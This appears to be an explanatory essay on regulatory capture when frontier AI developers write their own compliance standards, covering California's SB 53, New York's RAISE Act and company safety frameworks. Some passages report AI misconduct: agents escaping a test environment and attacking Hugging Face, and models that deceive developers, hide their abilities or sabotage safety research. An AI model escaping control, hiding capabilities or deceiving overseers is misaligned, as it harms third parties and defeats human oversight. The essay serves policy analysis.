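# Regulatory capture when frontier AI developers write their own compliance standards

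## What is regulatory capture, and who can write a safety standard?

Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation toward the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. Scholars developed the idea in the twentieth century from the history of agencies that oversaw railways, airlines and broadcasting. It now comes up often in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), especially about frontier developers (or "developers"), the small number of companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several laws and codes judge these companies against compliance standards, which are written practices that an authority later uses to assess a company's conduct. The concern is that the developers wrote those standards or helped to write them, which may weaken oversight.

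Critics say that oversight loses its independence when frontier AI developers write their own compliance standards. Defenders respond that developers know the most about their own systems and that government rules go out of date quickly. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as capture and how much of the oversight a company can do before anyone should worry.

### How an industry can win its own regulation

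In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He was disputing the common view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. The state can coerce people, which no company can do, and an industry can profit from that power in four ways. It can seek cash subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or fixed prices. Stigler thought that industries often prefer limits on competitors to cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms to share it. US quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, though he estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied the industry just as well.

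Stigler's main example was the regulation of trucks. By the early 1930s every US state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler compared the states and found looser weight limits where farmers had more trucks, where railways hauled freight over longer distances and so had less to fear from trucks, and where the roads were better. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The finding about roads may not reflect private interests, since a state with poor roads had a good public reason to keep heavy trucks off them.

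An essay in ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, credits the economist Mancur Olson with an explanation of why the public tolerates regulatory capture. A small group of producers can organise to lobby, finance campaigns and reward politicians with jobs after they leave office, while consumers seldom organise because they are numerous, scattered and poorly informed.

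Readers now treat Stigler's article as the founding text on regulatory capture, but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in it. An anniversary essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and gives the famous sentence about industry acquiring regulation as the main example.

### When influence becomes capture

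Stigler also recommended inferring the purpose of a law's makers from its actual effects. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject that method. They cite the economist Roger Noll's observation that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners will almost certainly find some. They define capture as regulation being "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Under their definition, anyone alleging capture should state what the public interest was in a form that evidence could contradict, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted to bring about this shift and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

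Hardly any alleged case of regulatory capture has been proven. Stigler had noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. Carpenter and Moss think the Board probably comes closer than any other American agency to a proven case, but even there they find the evidence of the airlines' intent and action elusive. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a later chapter of the same book, Carpenter (2014) argues that most studies over several generations have shown only that an agency's decisions correlated with an industry's wishes, which can happen because the industry and the public wanted the same thing.

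A rule that an industry likes does not prove capture, and neither does successful lobbying. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese gives three reasons in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, published in The Regulatory Review. First, anyone can observe lobbying, but nobody can observe what regulators would have done without it, so its influence is hard to establish. Second, whether the industry benefited depends on the baseline. If lobbyists cut the cost of a rule from tens of billions of dollars to a few billion, the industry is better off than under the first draft but worse off than under no rule. Third, the public may lose nothing, because the first draft may have imposed costs far out of proportion to its benefits. For example, a developer that talks a regulator out of a useless safety test has influenced policy and saved money, but it has not captured the regulator.

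Wei, Ezell and colleagues accept the same distinction for AI in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They regard some industry participation as inevitable and even desirable, because it gives regulators technical expertise. Most of the experts they interviewed did not think US AI policy was already captured.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests reduce the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. They call it strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or replaced entirely. They also describe another kind, corrosive capture, in which firms get rules or enforcement made less strict than the law intended or the public interest would recommend. Stigler's incumbents, by contrast, wanted more regulation to keep rivals out.

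A safety standard that an AI developer writes could fail the public by requiring too little or by keeping out new competitors. According to Wei and colleagues, most commentators on AI who speak of capture mean Stigler's version, in which established companies support demanding rules, such as licences, that newcomers cannot meet.

A company-written standard also changes which parts of Carpenter and Moss's test are hard to apply. The industry's action is documented, since the company wrote the text. The starting point is harder to find, because a new field may have no earlier public standard from which policy could have shifted. Carpenter, in ProMarket, suggests inferring the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld, but this helps only where a legislature has said what level of safety it wants. Intent is still hard to establish, because a lenient threshold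 may reflect self-interest or the honest uncertainty of engineers working on something new.

Carpenter and Moss concede that requiring proof of intent may lead scholars to miss real cases of capture, but they accept this because they think false alarms are far more common. That requirement is reasonable for accusations about the past, but legislators deciding who should write a standard can guard against a conflict of interest without first proving that anyone has exploited it.

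### Money, information and shared outlook

Money can influence a regulator without a bribe. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, several federal agencies supervised US banks, and a bank could change its legal form to come under the least rigorous of them. According to the legal scholar James Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks, seems to have courted these fee-paying "customers" with the promise of lax regulation. It let one of them, IndyMac, backdate a capital injection so that the bank looked sounder than it was. The prospect of a job can influence individual officials much as fees can influence an agency. Between 2009 and the middle of 2010, 148 former employees of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists. That figure shows how common the move had become, but not that any of them had traded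 a decision for a job.

A company can also capture a regulator through information, without paying anyone. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2010) uses the term information capture for the use of information to control, or at least dominate, what a regulator decides. When US agencies make a rule, they must consider the material that outsiders submit, and administrative law does not limit how much outsiders can send. A company can therefore submit so much complex material that only well-informed insiders can still follow the decision, as Wagner (2011) explains in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*. The risk grows with information asymmetry, in which the company knows much more than its regulator about the product. Frontier AI is a clear instance, because the developer builds the model and can test it long before anyone outside sees it.

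Officials may also come to see the world as the industry does, which Kwak calls cultural capture. He argues that regulators more readily accept views from people they see as members of their own group, as higher in status, or as part of their social circle. In 2010, staff setting up a new US consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution. One of its executives introduced himself to someone he took for a member of the visiting team. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who worked for the institution's existing regulator.

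Kwak admits that this influence is almost impossible to prove, since officials who adopt the industry's view can nearly always give respectable reasons for it. He still thinks ignoring it is a mistake, because a system that guards only against self-interest leaves every other channel of influence open. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a shared outlook counts as capture only if firms set out to create it and the public suffers as a result, but the official can be entirely sincere.

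### What a developer promises in a safety framework

In a safety framework, a developer sets out which dangers it tests its models for and what it does when a model fails a test. OpenAI published its first in December 2023. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level in a dangerous ability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal group recommends a decision, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process.

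The threshold for cyberattacks shows how specific such a commitment can be. As OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

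Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had halted one kind of training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, citing Astra and a July incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first model to do so.

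Defenders of company-written standards can fairly cite this episode, because OpenAI followed its own rule and accepted delay and expense. But the account comes from OpenAI, which also decided when the rule applied, what the pause covered and when it ended. During the pause, it also announced that it would "evolve" the framework. The changes it described were stricter, but the same freedom would let it loosen a commitment that had become inconvenient.

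### Four jobs and three arrangements

The Astra case involved four jobs: writing the standard, running the test, judging the result, and paying whoever does the other three. OpenAI did nearly all of this work. It planned to let government agencies and selected AI safety organisations do some of the testing, but the company would still judge the results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) still describes a review by the company's own advisory group and oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

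Writing a standard, testing against it, judging compliance and paying for the work each give a different kind of power. The writer chooses which dangers count and where the threshold lies. The tester decides how hard to push a model to reveal what it can do, and the judge decides the doubtful cases. The payer can often take its business elsewhere. American savings banks had a public regulator that could write rules and judge compliance, but the banks' fees still gave it a reason to be lenient. Moving one job to an independent body therefore does not prevent capture if the company can still influence that body through another job.

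Anthropic, a rival developer, is a mixed case. It describes its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary (Anthropic, 2026). The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on external review that covers the selection of reviewers. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) welcomed the February version's greater transparency but noted that the company's new reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

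Industry and government can divide the work of writing and enforcing rules in three broad ways. In self-regulation, the industry writes and enforces its own rules. In co-regulation, the industry writes the rules or helps write them, and a public authority approves, supervises or enforces them. Under direct government regulation, a public authority writes and enforces the rules.

| Job | Self-regulation | Co-regulation | Direct government rules |
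|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | The company or an industry body | The industry, alone or with others, sometimes subject to public approval | A public authority |
| Running the test | The company or a tester it chooses | Usually the company, or a private body under public supervision | A public authority, or the company by a prescribed method |
| Judging the result | The company or an industry body | A public authority, or a private body that answers to one | A public authority |
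| Paying | The industry | Usually the industry | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees |

Co-regulation covers the widest range of arrangements. In some, an authority can reject a draft standard, which gives it much more control than an authority that can only punish a company for departing from its own standard. A developer's safety framework is self-regulation on its own, but becomes part of co-regulation once a law lets officials hold the developer to it, as some recent laws do.

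In May, OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice. The Code is a voluntary document from 2025 that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The new framework is based on OpenAI's existing Preparedness Framework, so the practices OpenAI presents to regulators in California and Brussels start from a text it wrote for itself.

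## Why do AI laws judge developers by standards they wrote themselves?

The leading developers published safety frameworks before any law required one, and lawmakers built on those frameworks. In the findings that open *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), California legislators called the voluntary frameworks an industry best practice but complained that some developers reported too little and too unevenly. They made the frameworks compulsory, and New York followed with a similar law, the RAISE Act. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (an article from the Midas Project, a watchdog group) that politics left lawmakers able to pass something only by working with the industry's approach. The arrangement also has a serious defence on its merits.

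### Expertise, speed and the limits of regulators

Writing a useful standard takes detailed knowledge of what a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model released that February, illustrates this. To decide whether the model could assist serious cyberattacks, OpenAI's staff studied past attacks and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. They then chose a test for each skill, including one with 15 scenarios in which the model must break into emulated computer networks. Few public agencies could have designed this evaluation from scratch.

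The tests also changed faster than legislation could. OpenAI introduced the emulated networks in April 2025, removed trivial tasks from a separate set of hacking challenges in July, and added more network scenarios in August, November and February 2026. A law prescribing the April 2025 tests would have needed amending by July.

Lawmakers face the same problem when they define which models a law covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computing power on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.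 Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should target large developers instead of particular models and should often focus on the companies' procedures. They doubt that an agency could keep technical thresholds current, partly because government is short of technical expertise.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument supports flexible law more than it supports company-written standards. They take no position on how demanding the requirements should be, and a public body could in principle write flexible standards too. According to Gallagher, Ball has gone further elsewhere and regards SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules as arguably a strength, because he thinks technologists should lead while the technology is changing so fast.

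A regulator may also find it easier to assess a safety practice than to specify one. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares principles, such as a requirement that frontier AI systems be safe and secure, with rules, such as a requirement to test for dangerous abilities by a named protocol. Rules are clearer to developers and easier to enforce, but they can go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator who is unsure which conduct would best reduce the danger. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles and probably moving towards rules over time.

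Judging developers by standards they wrote themselves makes sense in practice. An inspector who could not design a test for autonomous hacking might still notice that a company had run its test on an older model, or had given outside experts two days to do a month's work.

Schuett and colleagues base their advice on seven assumptions. The first three are that frontier AI risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. The next three are that regulators have limited expertise and information, that they can judge a company's practices better than they can set detailed rules, and that developers can cope with some uncertainty about what the law requires. The last is that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. For that reason, they want regulators and third parties to oversee closely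 how developers apply the principles, and they want governments to build up their own capacity urgently. Their work therefore supports company-written standards only if they come with this supervision.

Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer set out an older and more general version of the reasoning in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A regulator can dictate the equipment a firm uses or limit its results, such as the pollution it emits. It can also require the firm to study its own hazards and plan how to control them, which Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation. In food safety, one of their cases, a processor works out where contamination could enter its production line, sets controls at those points and keeps records that inspectors can check.

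Coglianese and Lazer found that letting firms write their own standards can work well when firms differ too much for one technique to suit them all and regulators have trouble measuring results. Frontier AI clearly meets the second condition, because the aim is to have no catastrophes, so regulators can't judge a developer by counting them. Whether it meets the first is less clear, since a handful of companies build broadly similar models, although their methods change quickly. Coglianese and Lazer also warned that regulators have to step in at several stages of a firm's work and that people disagree about what good management is. Food inspectors can check a processor's records against bacteria on a swab, but AI regulators have no test that direct.

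### What California requires, and what it leaves open

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

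Each large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten topics. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the review before release and the use of outside assessors. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased models, incident response, internal governance and the risks of using the developer's own models inside the company. Finally, it must describe how the developer updates the framework and takes account of national, international and industry standards.

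A developer therefore has to address each topic, but it chooses nearly all of the content.

| Subject | What SB 53 requires | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | A description of its thresholds and how it assesses them | Which abilities to test for, how, and where the line falls |
| Safeguards | A description of how it applies them | Which safeguards to use, how strong they are, and whether to hold back a model |
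| Outside assessors | A description of its approach, and a summary of their involvement with each new model | Whether to use any, and how much access to give them |
| Changes to the framework | A yearly review, and publication of any material change with a justification within 30 days | Whether to loosen or tighten it |
| Models in internal use | Summaries of risk assessments for the state's Office of Emergency Services | The schedule, if it prefers a reasonable alternative to every three months |

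No official has to approve a framework before it applies. The developer may redact parts of what it publishes to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can.

A large developer breaks the law if it fails to publish or send a required document in compliant form, makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the lowest level at which these duties apply, takes in $1 million in under 18 hours.

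Breaches are hard to detect from outside the company, so the law also protects certain employees. Staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents may report dangers or violations to the Attorney General, and they can sue an employer that retaliates. California has also begun to build the capacity that Schuett and colleagues called for. Hirst and Hossain report in *California continues to lead on AI with new legislation and enforcement steps* that the Attorney General planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". These hires would add expertise for enforcing developers' promises, but the Attorney General would still have no power to rewrite them.

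### How New York's law differs

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The changes mostly brought the law into line with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the demands on developers shrank after the technology industry pushed back against the stronger safeguards the sponsors wanted. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, this is evidence of industry action, but it does not show that the original penalties served the public better.

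New York's amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, still goes further than California's in several ways. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a framework describing "in detail" how a developer "handles" the same ten topics, while California's law requires a description of how the developer "approaches" them. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York officials must also agree to any different schedule a developer wants for reporting on models it uses internally.

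New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office and pay a proportionate share of its running costs. Unlike the savings banks that could choose a more lenient federal supervisor, a developer can avoid this office only by keeping its frontier models out of New York. The law also lets the office make rules to carry it out, including extra reporting and publication requirements. That power clearly covers more disclosure, but it is much less clear that the office could use it to impose a safety threshold.

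The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (May 2026) would require a state office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", and to review those standards every year. The bill went to committee. If it passed, developers would still write their own frameworks, but officials would decide whether they were good enough. Illinois instead requires independent audits, and Congress has considered federal rules.

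### A weak promise kept and a strict promise broken

Suppose a developer called Alder treats a model as dangerous only if it can disable a national power grid without human help. If a model reaches that level, Alder's executives will "consider appropriate safeguards", and the company will use outside testers "where useful". Its framework has a short passage on each of the ten topics. Alder then builds a model that could help an amateur break into a hospital's network. The model is well below the company's threshold, so Alder releases it without further safeguards and accurately reports its assessment results.

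The Attorney General would have little basis for a case against Alder, which published its framework, addressed every topic, did what it had promised and told no lies. The state could argue that such thin passages do not amount to a compliant document, but SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety that Alder could have failed to meet. New York requires detail, so the thin passages would be easier to challenge there, but a long and precise account of the power-grid threshold would probably still comply.

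Birch, a competitor, treats any model as dangerous if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. It promises that independent experts will test such a model for 30 days before release. When a rival announces a launch date, Birch ends the testing after 20 days and releases the model. The experts had found nothing serious, but Birch has still violated its own framework and could face a penalty of up to $1 million. If it also claims to have followed the framework, the state could allege a second violation.

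Only Birch has broken the law, even though its model faced far more scrutiny than Alder's. Birch could have avoided the first violation by changing its promised 30 days of testing to 20 before it cut the testing short. SB 53 allows a developer to make a material change first and publish it, with a justification, within 30 days. Developers therefore have a reason to promise less.

Defenders can reply that Birch should be punished. Customers and officials may have relied on its promise, and a published framework is worthless if the company can ignore it whenever a rival moves. Publication also lets journalists and legislators see how little Alder has promised, and they may press it to do better. These are good reasons to enforce promises, but they do not explain why the law should accept a promise as weak as Alder's.

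### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI treated it as its first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity. The company's Preparedness Framework calls for special safeguards on models with that rating, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards, and so of breaking a promise that SB 53 had made legally binding. OpenAI disputed this and said it was confident that it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Fortune).

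OpenAI's defence depended on what its own framework meant. In the safety report released with the model, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any High cybersecurity rating triggered these safeguards for internal use. It said it had meant them to apply only when the rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability, and promised to make this clearer in later versions of the framework. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording did not look ambiguous to him, according to Nolan.

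OpenAI's interpretation still left open whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy. The company admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. The evidence in its report is mixed. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saw the model make progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI wrote that the model's results on emulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI also conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which checked activity only after the fact, would not have been adequate against these risks. Whether OpenAI complied may therefore depend almost entirely on which reading of the framework is correct.

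SB 53 offers little guidance on how to interpret an ambiguous framework. It includes a defence for reasonable statements made in good faith, which might protect OpenAI's claim that it had complied, but the defence does not cover the separate offence of failing to follow a framework. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. A similar rule would suit frameworks well, but SB 53 does not contain one. A developer can therefore publish a demanding commitment, release a model that seems to fall under it, and then explain that the commitment meant something narrower.

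The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty over the release has come to light, nor has any official finding that OpenAI complied. The accusation came from a small group that read public documents, which shows that outsiders can check a developer against what it has published. But they may be unable to reach a conclusion when the answer depends on tests inside the company.

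Other developers have read their commitments narrowly. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, adopted a rule in August 2025 against deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the rule did not cover coding models, according to Gallagher. In February 2026 Google released an improved version of its "Deep Think" mode, which scored more than twice as high on a reasoning test as the underlying Gemini model. Google's framework requires a new evaluation after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about this, a spokesperson said the earlier model's evaluation applied, and later added that Google had run further safety tests. The Midas Project is an accuser in these disputes, but it gives dates and figures that anyone can check.

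California did sue OpenAI in November 2026, but over a different event. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a testing environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face informed it, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state accuses the company of using a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singled out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

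The state based its two claims on older, more general laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. It seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). A public nuisance claim does not depend on what a developer has promised, so it could reach a company like Alder. But courts usually apply such laws after something has gone wrong. SB 53's duty to report incidents might not have covered the attack. Loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

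### How developers have rewritten their frameworks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally tied specified safeguards to dangerous abilities and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said Anthropic could not bind itself alone while rivals were "blazing ahead".

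Anthropic had already separated its detailed promises from its legal ones by publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. SB 53 allows this because it requires a framework but does not require it to be the company's strictest. A materially misleading statement in the voluntary policy about how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk would still violate the law. But Anthropic would not have to publish a justification for changing the policy unless the policy also formed part of the framework it uses to comply.

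In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, loosening some parts and tightening others. It reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. Before doing so, it would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and said it would handle the problem through its rules for model behaviour and product use. It tightened the framework by adding areas for further research, including long-range autonomy, the ability at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

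Google DeepMind made its commitments more conditional in February 2025. It said in its revised Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because society would be safe only if all of them did. That September it tightened the framework by adding a threshold for models that could manipulate people harmfully. It also extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities, reasoning that a model can be dangerous before its public release.

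The three companies revised different commitments, but each cited its competitors' conduct as a reason for loosening or qualifying them. The reason is plausible, because a developer that pauses alone loses business and may not make the world much safer. But it better supports a common rule than letting each company revise its own, since a rule binding every developer would remove the disadvantage of being careful. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its reasons for any material change to its legal framework, but no official has to find them convincing.

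## How could standards written by developers distort oversight?

Alder, the invented developer that kept its weak promises, broke no law. Critics of company-written standards think real developers could end up in the same position, and their argument has five steps:

1. The standard that costs a developer least is usually not the one that serves the public best.
2. The regulator knows less than the developer, so it has trouble telling a weak standard from a good one.
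3. The developer's text leaves the developer room to decide what the text requires.
4. Officials check the developer's conduct against the text, but not whether the text is adequate.
5. The text then spreads into statutes, into the way courts judge negligence, and into the criteria that auditors apply.

Defenders have a reasonable reply to each step, though some of the replies are much better than others.

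### Who bears the cost of an accident

Suppose a developer is choosing safeguards for a new model, and an accident would do $10 billion of harm. Light safeguards cost $10 million and leave a 2% chance of an accident, medium ones cost $40 million and leave a 0.5% chance, and strict ones cost $100 million and leave a 0.1% chance. The expected harm is the chance of an accident multiplied by $10 billion. Suppose also that lawsuits, fines and lost customers would make the developer bear 10% of any harm, while other people bear the rest.

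| Safeguards | Cost | Expected harm | Developer's total (cost plus 10% of harm) | Society's total (cost plus all harm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | $10m | $200m | $30m | $210m |
| Medium | $40m | $50m | $45m | $90m |
| Strict | $100m | $10m | $101m | $110m |

The developer does best with light safeguards, which save it $15 million compared with medium ones but leave society $120 million worse off. Medium safeguards are best for society, because moving to strict ones adds $60 million of spending and prevents only $40 million of expected harm. A developer that writes its own standard has the same financial reason to write a light one, even if nobody at the company is dishonest.

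The developer's choice of safeguards depends on its share of the harm. Light safeguards cost it $10 million plus its share of $200 million in harm, and medium ones cost it $40 million plus its share of $50 million. The totals are equal when its share is 20%. Above that, the developer chooses medium safeguards even if no regulator requires them.

Some opponents of new AI regulation think the share is already high. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, argued this in a September 2026 post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). Sacks wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack, and that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably. He concluded that giving up some raw power for reliability was good business.

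He is probably right about harm to a developer's own customers. A company whose AI agent deletes its files can cancel its subscription and sue. But when a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the patients never bought anything from the developer, and they would have to connect their injuries to one model. If victims could prove this in one case out of four, and courts then made the developer pay 40% of the loss, its share would average 10%. A big enough accident could also cost more than the company can pay. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 adds almost nothing, since $1 million is a hundredth of one percent of $10 billion. Compulsory insurance is one way to raise the share.

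Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also doubts that reputation is enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he describes the company's hope that developers will compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top", but warns that commercial incentives can also spur a race to the bottom. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on choices such as which safeguards developers use and how they test them. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants compliance to be mandatory, as it is in aviation, because a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public.

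Reputation and liability therefore narrow the gap between the developer's choice and the public's. Whether they close it depends on how much of the harm the developer actually bears, which nobody has measured and which probably varies a lot between kinds of accident.

### What the regulator cannot see

A regulator who had the table above would reject light safeguards, but a real regulator would have to get most of those figures from the developer. Even the developer could only estimate them, because nobody knows how to measure a frontier model's chance of causing a catastrophe to within a percentage point. In the example, light safeguards would look best for society if the regulator believed they left a risk below 0.8% instead of 2%. The developer could create that impression without lying, by reporting the more optimistic of two honest estimates or choosing a test that its model happened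 to do well on.

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who gave several examples of how companies use what they know. One noted that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, while other companies were still releasing such information. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds" and compared this to disputing the military's statistics with the military, which knows more and can always produce new ones. An AI ethics researcher complained that companies treated the demographic diversity of generated images and text as the main measure of ethical AI, though the researcher thought it did not cover even a sliver of the problems.

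Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, warned of a "tokenocracy" in which only people who have access to AI chips and can pay to use the models can do the research needed to hold developers accountable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026).

Rival developers have the equipment, the expertise and a commercial reason to expose a competitor's weak claims. Each can test the others' released models, and a regulator could ask one company's engineers what they think of another's safety case. This scrutiny works well when one company falls below common practice, but much less well when common practice is itself too lax, because a company that persuaded the regulator of this would have to meet the higher standard too. Rivals also cannot see the models a company uses only in-house or its internal tests, such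 as the one in which the attack on Hugging Face began.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information they need, and gives this as a reason why developers were at first asked only for transparency. He now wants qualified third parties to test the most powerful models, and the government to be able to block a model based on the results. Regulators can learn more by getting their own access to the models, so their lack of information is a reason not to rely on developers' accounts alone, but it isn't an argument against public regulation.

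### Why vague promises are safer

A safety framework has to leave some questions open, because one that fixed every test in advance would soon be useless. But the developer that wrote the framework usually settles those questions too, as OpenAI did when it explained which safeguards its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

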